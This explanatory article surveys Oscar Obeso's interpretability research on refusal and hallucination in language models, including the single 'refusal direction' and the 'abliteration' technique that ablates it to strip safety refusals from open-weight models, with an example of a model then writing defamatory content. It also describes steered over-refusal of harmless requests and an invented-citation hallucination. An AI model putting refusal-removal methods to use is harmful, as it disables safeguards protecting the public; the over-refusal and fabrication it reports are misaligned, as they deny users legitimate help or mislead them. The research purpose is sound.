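# Oscar Balcells Obeso's research on refusal and hallucination in language models

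## Who is Oscar Balcells Obeso, and what does a reader need to know to follow the work?

Oscar Balcells Obeso, who also publishes as Oscar Obeso, is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the numbers inside a neural network produce its behaviour. While at ETH Zürich, a Swiss technical university, Obeso co-wrote three papers on large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. The first (2024) is about why a chatbot refuses harmful requests. The second (also 2024) is about how it distinguishes names it has facts about from names it doesn't. The third (2025) is about detecting invented names and dates while the chatbot is still writing.

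Developers make a chatbot in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of writing, which produces a base model. They then train it to converse and follow instructions, which produces a chat model. In the second stage, the model also learns to refuse. In a safety refusal, the model declines a request as harmful, such as one for bomb-making instructions. In a knowledge refusal, it declines a question because it lacks the information, such as the birthday of a made-up basketball player. A model that lacks the information and answers anyway will often hallucinate, meaning it produces fluent output that is false or unsupported by evidence.

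Obeso and co-authors studied what happens inside a language model when it refuses or hallucinates, and looked for ways to read or change those internal processes. Typing questions reveals only a model's outward behaviour, so this work requires open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

### From SPAR to the three papers

Obeso began working on refusal in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs people new to AI safety with a mentor. Nina Panickssery, who published as Nina Rimsky at the time, mentored Obeso and Andy Arditi on the project. Their first results came out on 8 December 2023 in *Refusal mechanisms* (andyrdt, 2023), a post that Obeso co-authored; andyrdt is Arditi's username. The post describes experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta chat model with seven billion parameters.

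Arditi and Obeso wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions from a single template, so that a request for a bomb differed from a request for a pie only in the object. They ran the model on a harmful instruction, stored its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and copied some of them into a run on a harmless one. They used this method, called activation patching, to find six attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. When they copied in the output of those heads and doubled it, the model refused to explain how to make a pie or a teddy bear. They then reduced the heads' contribution to a single list of numbers. Adding that list to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model comply with a harmful one.

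They had hoped to trace the whole chain of components behind refusal but made only limited progress, so they turned to the coarser question of whether one direction inside the model controls it. With three more co-authors, they published a preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on 27 April 2024. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), followed in June and reported such a direction in each of 13 chat models. Arditi and colleagues presented it that year in the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

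Arditi led that project. Obeso ran the first experiments that added a direction to the model's activations, and he and Arditi implemented and ran all the experiments in the paper. The preview describes the work as a product of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which brings new researchers to Berkeley for 12 weeks under a mentor. Arditi and colleagues are more exact in the full paper's acknowledgements, where they credit SPAR for the part that Arditi and Obeso did together, and MATS for Arditi and a third author, Aaquib Syed. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on risks from advanced AI, provided funding.

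As far as the acknowledgements show, Obeso's own work in MATS starts with the second paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* The mentor was Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised about 50 of the programme's alumni, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* profile. In the paper, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified directions that track whether a model recognises a film, a song, a city or a basketball player. Javier Ferrando, of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and Obeso are equal first authors. The Long-Term Future Fund again paid for part of the work, and the paper appeared at ICLR, another leading conference, in 2025.

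Obeso led the third project, published as *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). The team trained small classifiers to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. According to the paper's contribution note, Obeso built the datasets, designed the main experimental framework and ran most of the experiments. Arditi led the writing and worked out how to keep the more powerful detectors from changing the model's answers. Ferrando tried out early ways of labelling the data, and Nanda was the main supervisor. Obeso and Ferrando did their work as part of MATS with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, while the Anthropic Fellows Program supported Arditi. Nanda directed a further grant to the project through Manifund, a platform where selected individuals give out charitable funds.

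According to the same MATS profile, Nanda has become more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, and more hopeful about practical uses such as monitoring. The work in the three papers similarly moves from studying a mechanism to building a detector, but that alone doesn't show why Obeso's research changed in this way. The public record of Obeso's career consists of these papers and the forum posts that preceded the first of them. Obeso wrote all of them with co-authors, so the opinions in them are shared.

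### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers, and each list is 4,096 numbers long.

Layers do not replace the list that reaches them. Each one reads it, computes a correction and adds the correction back:

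new activation = old activation + what the attention heads add + what the feed-forward network adds

The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so what an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it out.

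All three papers rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a property such as sentiment or truthfulness varies along a particular direction in the space of activations. The direction need not match any one of the 4,096 numbers, just as north-east is a direction on a map but not one of its axes. The hypothesis is a working assumption, and it could be true of some properties and not others.

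The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference in means. For example, suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers, which average (3, 1) on positive film reviews and (1, 1) on negative ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), which shows that sentiment affects the first number and not the second. The subtraction works the same way in a real model, where activations have thousands of numbers. It works best when the two sets of texts differ in little besides the property of interest, which is why the 2023 instructions all followed one template.

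### Ablation and steering

Finding a direction this way shows that the model represents two sets of texts differently. Determining whether the model's behaviour depends on that difference requires an intervention.

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction and leaves the rest alone. Write *x* for the activation and *u* for the direction scaled to length one. The new activation is then

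*x′* = *x* − (*x* · *u*) *u*

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the toy model *u* is (1, 0). A review with activation (2.5, 4) has 2.5 units along that direction, and taking them away leaves (0, 4). If the model called the review positive before and cannot do so now, it needed the direction. Ablation is in this sense a test of necessity. Real experiments usually repeat the removal at every layer, since a later layer could otherwise write the same information back in.

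Steering adds the direction instead of removing it, either at full strength or at some multiple of it. Adding (2, 0) moves the review at (2.5, 4) to (4.5, 4). It also moves an average negative review from (1, 1) to (3, 1), where the average positive review sits. If the model then treats that negative review as positive, adding the direction was enough to produce the behaviour, so steering tests sufficiency. The direction's length matters for steering but not for ablation. Adding (4, 0) moves a review twice as far as adding (2, 0), while ablating either one gives the same result.

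A direction can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Under the 2023 post, Arditi wrote that the model still refused harmful requests as firmly as before when the researchers switched off the six attention heads or replaced their output with the output from a harmless request. The heads could produce a refusal, but they weren't necessary, because the model had other ways to produce one. In the later paper, Arditi and colleagues made the much stronger claim that a single direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

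Both tests can mislead. Ablation in the toy model sets the first number to 0, but even negative reviews average 1, so the resulting activation may have been rare in training. The model's behaviour could change for that reason alone. Steering with a large enough push has the same problem. It can also cause a behaviour through a direction that the model doesn't ordinarily use to produce it. A common check is to repeat the intervention with random directions of the same strength, as Ferrando and colleagues did, and see whether the behaviour changes as much.

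### Linear probes

A linear probe only reads. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In the notation of Obeso and colleagues, the probability for token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*)

where *h*ᵢ is the activation, *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training consists of adjusting *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels on a set of examples. For the film reviews, weights of (1, 0) and a constant of −2 would do. The average positive review then scores σ(1), about 0.73, and the average negative one σ(−1), about 0.27. The review at (2.5, 4) comes out at 0.62, on the positive side but not by much.

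Researchers usually evaluate such a detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0.

A probe on its own establishes only a correlation, however high its AUC. Suppose that people who enjoy a film write longer reviews, and that the first number in the toy model tracks length rather than approval. The probe would sort the reviews just as well, but ablating that number would not change the model's verdict, because the verdict never depended on it. A correlation that holds on new text is enough for an alarm, which is all the detection paper needs. The papers on refusal and on entities make claims about what causes a behaviour, which a probe alone could not have supported.

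### Sparse autoencoders

Differences in means and probes require the researcher to choose a property beforehand and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that needs no such choice. It learns a large dictionary of directions from ordinary text, and expresses each of the model's activations as a sum of a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and is either active or inactive on a given token.

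The version in the entity paper works in two steps. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a much longer list *a*(*x*), with one number for each latent. Any number below a learned threshold becomes zero, and the rest pass through unchanged. A decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its number and adds everything up, along with a constant, to get an approximation of *x*. During training the network pays two penalties:

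loss = (squared error of the approximation) + λ × (number of active latents)

The factor λ sets how much accuracy the network will give up to keep the list of active latents short.

A small example shows the effect of the second penalty. If the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the network could represent the activation (4, 4) exactly as four of the first plus four of the second, with two latents active, or as four of the third, with one. The penalty is lower with one latent active, so training favours that option. A dictionary with more entries than the activation has numbers can hold many directions like (1, 1). Researchers hope each will correspond to something a person can recognise, and often one does, but nothing in the loss guarantees it.

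Every latent has a direction, so researchers can also use it to steer the model. Ferrando and colleagues add a multiple of that direction to the residual stream, which amounts to increasing the latent's activation by hand. An SAE does not label its latents, so a researcher has to read the passages on which a latent is active, guess what they have in common, and check the guess on new examples.

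## Is refusal controlled by a single direction, and what follows for open-weight models?

### How the 2024 team found a direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, from five families: Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3. All were released in 2023 or 2024, so the results describe how models of that period refused. Qwen and Yi learned to refuse by imitating example answers, while Gemma and Llama learned from people's preferences between answers. A result that holds for all 13 is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one training method.

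The team ran each model on 128 harmful instructions, drawn from four public sets of test prompts, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They recorded activations at the few tokens that a chat model's fixed template adds after each instruction to mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. At those tokens the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer.

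The team then took the difference in means between the harmful and harmless instructions at each layer and each of these template tokens. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would yield 160 candidate directions. The researchers compared the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the one that was best at removing refusal when ablated and producing it when added, provided that it otherwise changed the model's behaviour very little.

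They had picked the direction because it succeeded at what they wanted to test, so they used different prompts for the final tests. Success on new prompts shows that the chosen direction works in general, but not that the other 159 candidates would have failed, which matters for the word "single" in the paper's title.

### Two causal tests

In the first test, the team ablated the direction at every layer and token while each model responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. In the second, they added the direction at one layer while each model responded to 100 harmless requests from Alpaca.

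They scored the answers to the harmful requests in two ways. For the refusal score, an answer counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This is quick but crude, since gibberish would count as compliance. For the safety score, Llama Guard 2, a Meta model trained to recognise harmful content, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. If both scores fall, the model is using fewer refusal phrases and giving more harmful answers.

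Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. When the direction was ablated, they refused less often and produced unsafe answers. Llama-3 8B, for example, wrote a defamatory article about a US president's supposed heroin addiction, which it had declined to write before. Steering with the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

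An intervention that broke the models might also stop them refusing, so the team compared their scores on standard tests with and without the direction. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, ARC covers science, and GSM8K contains math word problems. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

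| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three tests, the changes are small and go in both directions. Of the 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B changed by more than chance would explain. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because the test's questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and they consider all their measures of general quality flawed in some way.

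### Refusal or harm?

The authors call it the "refusal direction" because of what it does, but acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. Their method could not settle this, because the harmful instructions were both dangerous and likely to be refused while the harmless ones were neither, so subtracting one average from the other mixes the two properties. Steering may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have made the model refuse and then supply a reason, and the yoga reply fits either explanation.

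Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the end of the chat template, the activations for these requests grouped by whether the model refused. At the last token of the instruction, which comes earlier, they grouped by whether the request was harmful, so the team could extract a separate harmfulness direction there.

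Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers needed another test to tell the two apart. They took a harmless instruction and appended a question about whether it could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

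The test has a weakness because "No" is itself a word of refusal. If the refusal direction simply makes such words more likely, the model could have come to represent the request as harmful and still answered "No". A reader came close to this point in the comments under the team's online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. The team replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional label, and that the direction may work in a shallow way, by drawing out refusal words.

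Newer measurements also support the separation between harmfulness and refusal. Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model. *HARC* (2026) shows that the similarity varies with depth, that the directions are furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the overall pattern recurs in five model families. Since Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the template tokens, where Zhao's team found refusal, "refusal" now looks like a better name for that direction than "harm".

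### Is there only one?

The difference in means gives only one direction per layer and token, so it cannot show how many others would have worked. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started from random directions and adjusted them step by step until adding a direction produced refusal and ablating it removed refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. On seven models, ablating these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less, on average, than ablating the difference in means. So part of the drop seen in 2024 probably came from removing other information mixed into the averages, rather than from the absence of refusal.

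They then looked for whole regions of directions, called cones, with the same effect. A two-dimensional cone contains two directions at right angles and every mixture of them in positive amounts, like all the compass bearings between north and east. The team found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in a cone had less effect on refusal, particularly in small models.

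Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions also weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix the signals. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also required that ablating either direction leave the model's use of the other unchanged. Several directions met this requirement, although each new one had a weaker effect than the last. Ablating several together suppressed refusal more than ablating one, which is good evidence that they are not copies of one another. Wollschläger and colleagues caution that they trained every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that differ more.

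### Is it the same for every kind of refusal?

All of this concerns safety refusals, but models also decline when a question is incomplete, when they lack an ability, or when they are asked about human experiences such as childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, unsupported requests and harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. They extracted a direction for each category in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. On Gemma, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

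They then steered with each direction on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. On Gemma, all 11 directions raised both refusal rates to 92% or more, but the model refused in different ways. A direction taken from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, one taken from incomplete questions made it curt and confused, and the safety directions made it mention harm and illegality.

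Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions control refusal in the same way. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because any two directions will seem alike when steering is strong enough that a model refuses nearly everything. The direction for incomplete questions was also an exception on Qwen, where it left both rates at their starting level of about 50%.

Ablation showed more of a difference between the categories. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests. This seems at odds with the result on a pooled set of harmful prompts, where ablating the main safety direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. A direction averaged over all 11 categories reversed most of them, which the authors take as a sign that the categories share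 a common component. Using a sparse autoencoder and a method adapted from *Do I Know This Entity?*, they similarly found a small core of latents that are active across many kinds of refusal, and a long tail that are active in only one or a few.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (October 2026) found that one direction was enough to control safety refusal in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They tried one, two, three and five directions, and counted a number as enough if control improved up to that number and then levelled off, both when they added the directions and when they ablated them.

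Ablating five directions was not enough to remove refusal in general. To test this, the researchers told a model to decline every request, so that it refused even to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. On Llama, ablation did little to stop these refusals. On Qwen, it changed them but also made the answers incoherent. The comparison with safety refusals is imperfect because the team derived the safety directions from contrasting prompts and the general ones from contrasting answers. Still, the safety directions also had little effect on the instructed refusals, which suggests that the two kinds of refusal differ.

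### How one direction can suffice when there are several

These findings are compatible with the 2024 result, as a toy model can illustrate. The model adds up several warning signals and refuses when the total exceeds 3. An ordinary request scores 0 on all of them. A harmful request scores 4 on a "harm" signal, and an unanswerable question scores 4 on a "missing information" signal. Adding 4 to either signal makes the model refuse an ordinary request, so steering along two different directions has the same effect. Removing the harm signal stops safety refusals but not refusals of unanswerable questions. This is close to what Joad and colleagues observed.

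Suppose a harmful request raises two separate harm signals by 2 each. Removing either one lowers the total to 2, and the model complies. Each signal therefore passes the test of necessity even though there are two, just as Wollschläger and colleagues found several. Ablation and steering can show that a direction is enough to control a behaviour, but not that it is the only one or that the model's own processing is equally simple.

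The 2024 claim holds up well in a narrower form. In the chat models tested, one direction is enough to switch safety refusal on or off, but that direction is not unique, and the result does not extend to every kind of refusal. It is unknown how far it applies to the largest current models. The three later studies of the number of directions used models of at most 14 billion parameters, and Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not carry over to proprietary or future systems.

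### The debate over open weights

The finding led to what is now called "abliteration", a way to disable a model's refusals with little compute. It requires access to the model's weights, so it mainly affects open-weight models rather than those that users can reach only through a company's website.

Arditi and colleagues argued in the paper that their method "marginally lowers the bar" but does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because people could already undo refusal by training a model further. They also thought publishing would help, because policymakers and researchers needed to know how fragile the safeguards were. They considered the danger from the models of 2024 relatively low, but expected that it could become significant as models improved.

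Removing refusals has since become common. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), people published 3,471 original models with deliberately weakened safeguards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. The researchers also found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended such models. They classed 25% of these projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes.

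These numbers do not refute the authors' argument. The count starts before the refusal paper came out, includes models altered by further training, and measures published files rather than harm done. Nobody knows how many of these models would exist without the 2024 finding. But the authors could be right about the risk one method adds and still overlook a larger problem. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this added risk "marginal risk" and warn that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large total, even when each seems acceptable.

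Researchers disagree less about the safeguards themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) concluded in the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that technical protections for open-weight models "remain immature". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes them as "relatively easy to remove" and lists tests for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities. The 2025 update describes filtering dangerous material out of the training data as a more promising approach. A model that has not learned this material has less to reveal once its refusals are removed.

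In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that open-weight models make breakthrough research possible and broaden access to powerful tools. They reject a simple choice between open and closed, and they accept that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it. The research on refusal is an example of the research benefit they describe. A developer deciding whether to release a model would be unwise to count on refusal training as protection. It is safer to ask how much harm the model could help someone do once its refusals are gone.

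### Constructive uses

Understanding refusal can also help developers reduce false refusals of harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that uses the model's internal representation of harmfulness, regardless of whether the model is about to refuse. It can identify harmful requests that the model would answer and harmless ones that it would refuse. It performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained for such screening, and still worked after the team trained a model to accept harmful requests. The detector is more useful to a company running its own service than for protecting released weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the detector. Developers can also change the training data. Joad and colleagues cite Kim and Kim (2026), who reduced false refusals without a loss of safety by training models on the reasons for refusing instead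 of on stock apologies.

Stock apologies may also be part of why refusal is so easy to remove. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes that when most refusals in the training data begin with the same word, each example pushes the model's activations in nearly the same way, and refusal ends up concentrated along one direction. A measure known as stable rank estimates how many directions a set of changes is spread over. For the first words of the training refusals, it works out as

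stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first token)

If every refusal starts with "I", the value is 1. With 16 different openings in equal numbers, it is 16.

To test the idea, Labunets trained copies of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with a billion parameters, to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions. Each copy learned refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and Labunets compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the time. Ablating a single direction removed less of the refusal in copies trained on more openings. Labunets tested only this model and did not try ablating several directions at once, which might undo the benefit. Labunets calls varied wording "unlikely a complete defense".

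## How does a model tell whether it knows a person, film, city or song?

Unlike a safety refusal, which depends on the request, a knowledge refusal depends on what the model has learned. To decline a question about a made-up basketball player but answer one about LeBron James, a chat model needs some internal signal that separates the two names. Ferrando and colleagues looked for that signal in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

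### Sorting names into known and unknown

The team took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a free database of facts, along with attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace or a song's album. They turned the attributes into unfinished sentences, like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had the model complete them. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

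The authors acknowledge that these labels are noisy. A model may guess a city's country from the sound of its name, or know a lot about a player beyond the birthplace, birth date and teams that the test covers. They wanted two groups that differed clearly overall rather than a perfect classification.

### Picking the latents

The researchers then recorded the base model's activation at the last token of each name. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders trained on the base models, to find which latents were active. Every latent received two separation scores:

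unknown score = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

known score = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

A latent active on every unknown entity and no known entity would have an unknown score of 1. The team computed separate scores for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each latent by the lowest of its four scores. The invented numbers below show why they used the lowest score.

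| Invented latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Latent A has the better average but is nearly useless on cities, so it may track something narrower, such as obscure entertainment. Latent B is less accurate on three of the four types but works on all four, and the team's rule selects it. The team also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text.

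The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the top unknown-entity latent is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The team also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, which the models should not have known. The unknown latent was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama. The known latent was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. As expected, the unknown latent was active more often than the known latent in all three models, but it missed almost half of the new songs in the Gemma models. The team notes that some titles may have appeared in the training data anyway.

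Famous names are also easier to predict word by word than obscure ones, so the latents might only track how predictable a token is. The authors tested this on a large sample of web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between latent activity and token probability. These low correlations are weaker evidence against that explanation than usual, because the latents are so rarely active. The known latent in Gemma 2 2B is on for 0.6% of tokens. Even if those tokens were a full standard deviation more predictable than average, the correlation between its on-off pattern and token probability would be only about 0.08. The unknown latent in that model had a correlation of zero, so the objection is stronger against the known latent.

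### Steering the chat model

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these latents affect refusal by rephrasing the sentences as questions for the chat models. They counted a reply as a knowledge refusal if it contained a stock phrase about lacking information or access to a database. On 100 questions about unknown entities, Gemma 2 2B refused some of the time without any intervention. Steering with the unknown latent raised refusals to nearly 100% for every entity type. As a control, the team steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. Removing the unknown latent's direction from the model's weights, which amounts to ablating it everywhere, sharply reduced refusals.

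Steering with the known latent had less effect. It reduced refusals only slightly, though it could make the model invent facts. When asked for the birth date of a made-up player called Wilson Brown, Gemma 2 2B normally responded that it had no access to such details. With the known latent turned up, it described Brown as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

Results were weaker in the other two models. Llama already refused most questions about unknown entities, so the team also tried known ones. Steering with the unknown latent increased refusals, but steering with the known latent did not reduce them.

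The steering may also have produced unnatural activations, because the team added a vector about twice as long as the model's whole activation at that layer. They published the model's answers to one question at a range of steering strengths. The question was about Leo Barnhorst, a player the model did not know. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B said he was born in Berlin. At a strength of 200, it declined to answer. At 500, within the range of 400 to 550 used for the main results, it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply began with the fragment "criminator". In this example, steering well beyond the strength that produced a refusal made the output less reliable.

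*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence from a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, using a direction that tracks how familiar a name is. Steering towards "unfamiliar" made the model refuse every question about well-known entities, and steering towards "familiar" eliminated refusals for unknown and fabricated ones. All outputs passed the study's four checks for degenerate text. A separate direction in later layers suppressed refusal without changing familiarity, so the familiarity direction is not just a refusal direction. However, familiarity did not predict which unknown entities the model would refuse to discuss.

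The original latents came from the base model, but they also changed how the chat model refused. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training repurposes a mechanism the base model already has. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), other researchers make the latents a core part of a method for removing knowledge from a model.

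### How recognition could affect recall

Earlier research had found that when a model recalls a fact, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads move attributes from there to the position where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching and found a similar process in Gemma. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of the later heads promotes words like "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

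These heads attend more to a name when the model knows the entity. Steering with the unknown latent reduced that attention, even for known entities, and steering with the known latent increased it. The authors therefore propose that the latents regulate whether later heads retrieve an entity's attributes. Using 100 prompts, they compared the change in attention with the change caused by each of ten random latents. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons were statistically significant in the predicted direction.

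| Model | Known latent raises attention | Unknown latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The exception is the top unknown latent in Gemma 2 9B, although the second-ranked one passed nine of the ten tests. The team used much weaker steering here, at a strength of 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama, so unnatural activations are less of a concern for these results.

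The proposal explains why a model might fail to retrieve a fact, but not why the model then responds that it doesn't know instead of guessing.

### Evidence from Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced more of the steps from recognition to refusal in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, which play much the same role as latents, and mapped how the features influenced one another on particular prompts. They then tested the map by changing some of the features in the original model.

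When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of such a person. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that appeared to be active by default whenever a user asked the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied "Basketball". When the researchers activated the same known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

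The team also found a hallucination that fits this account. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude seems to have recognised the name, which was enough to switch off the refusal even though it did not know the answer.

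Lindsey and colleagues say their results corroborate the entity paper, and they do on the main point, because in both studies changing how a model represents a name changes whether it refuses. But the studies differ on which signal matters more. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown latent had a large effect on refusal and the known latent had a small one. In Claude, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong interventions and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

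It is also unclear whether other models start out inclined to refuse. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that have no definite answer or lack the necessary context. Before the model wrote anything, they calculated

margin = (score of the likeliest token that begins an answer) − (score of the likeliest token that begins an admission of ignorance)

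A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about the problem, but it was still positive for 27% of those questions on average. Components that pushed towards answering built up the margin through the earlier layers. Those that pushed towards abstaining acted mostly in the last fifth of the network and were often too weak to reverse it.

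This is nearly the opposite of the account for Claude, in which refusal is the default and recognition overrides it. Both could be correct, because the models differ and a question with missing context is a different problem from an unfamiliar name. The default-refusal mechanism should still count as a finding only about Claude 3.5 Haiku until someone shows it in another model.

### Knowing the name but not the answer

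The Karpathy example points to a limitation of sorting whole entities into known and unknown. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, built a similar dataset and found that Gemma 2 2B knew some facts but not others about 1,865 of 3,669 entities. They trained linear probes to predict, before the model answered, whether it would recall a particular fact. The probes reached an AUC of about 0.90 on both Gemma 2 models.

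That number probably overstates how well the probes would predict mistakes. Tamoyan and colleagues counted the right answer's tokens as known if they were among the 500 the model ranked most likely, and as forgotten if they were in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. A model can rank the right word 400th and still give a wrong answer. The model had also forgotten everything about some of the entities in the forgotten facts, so recognising names may have improved the probes' results.

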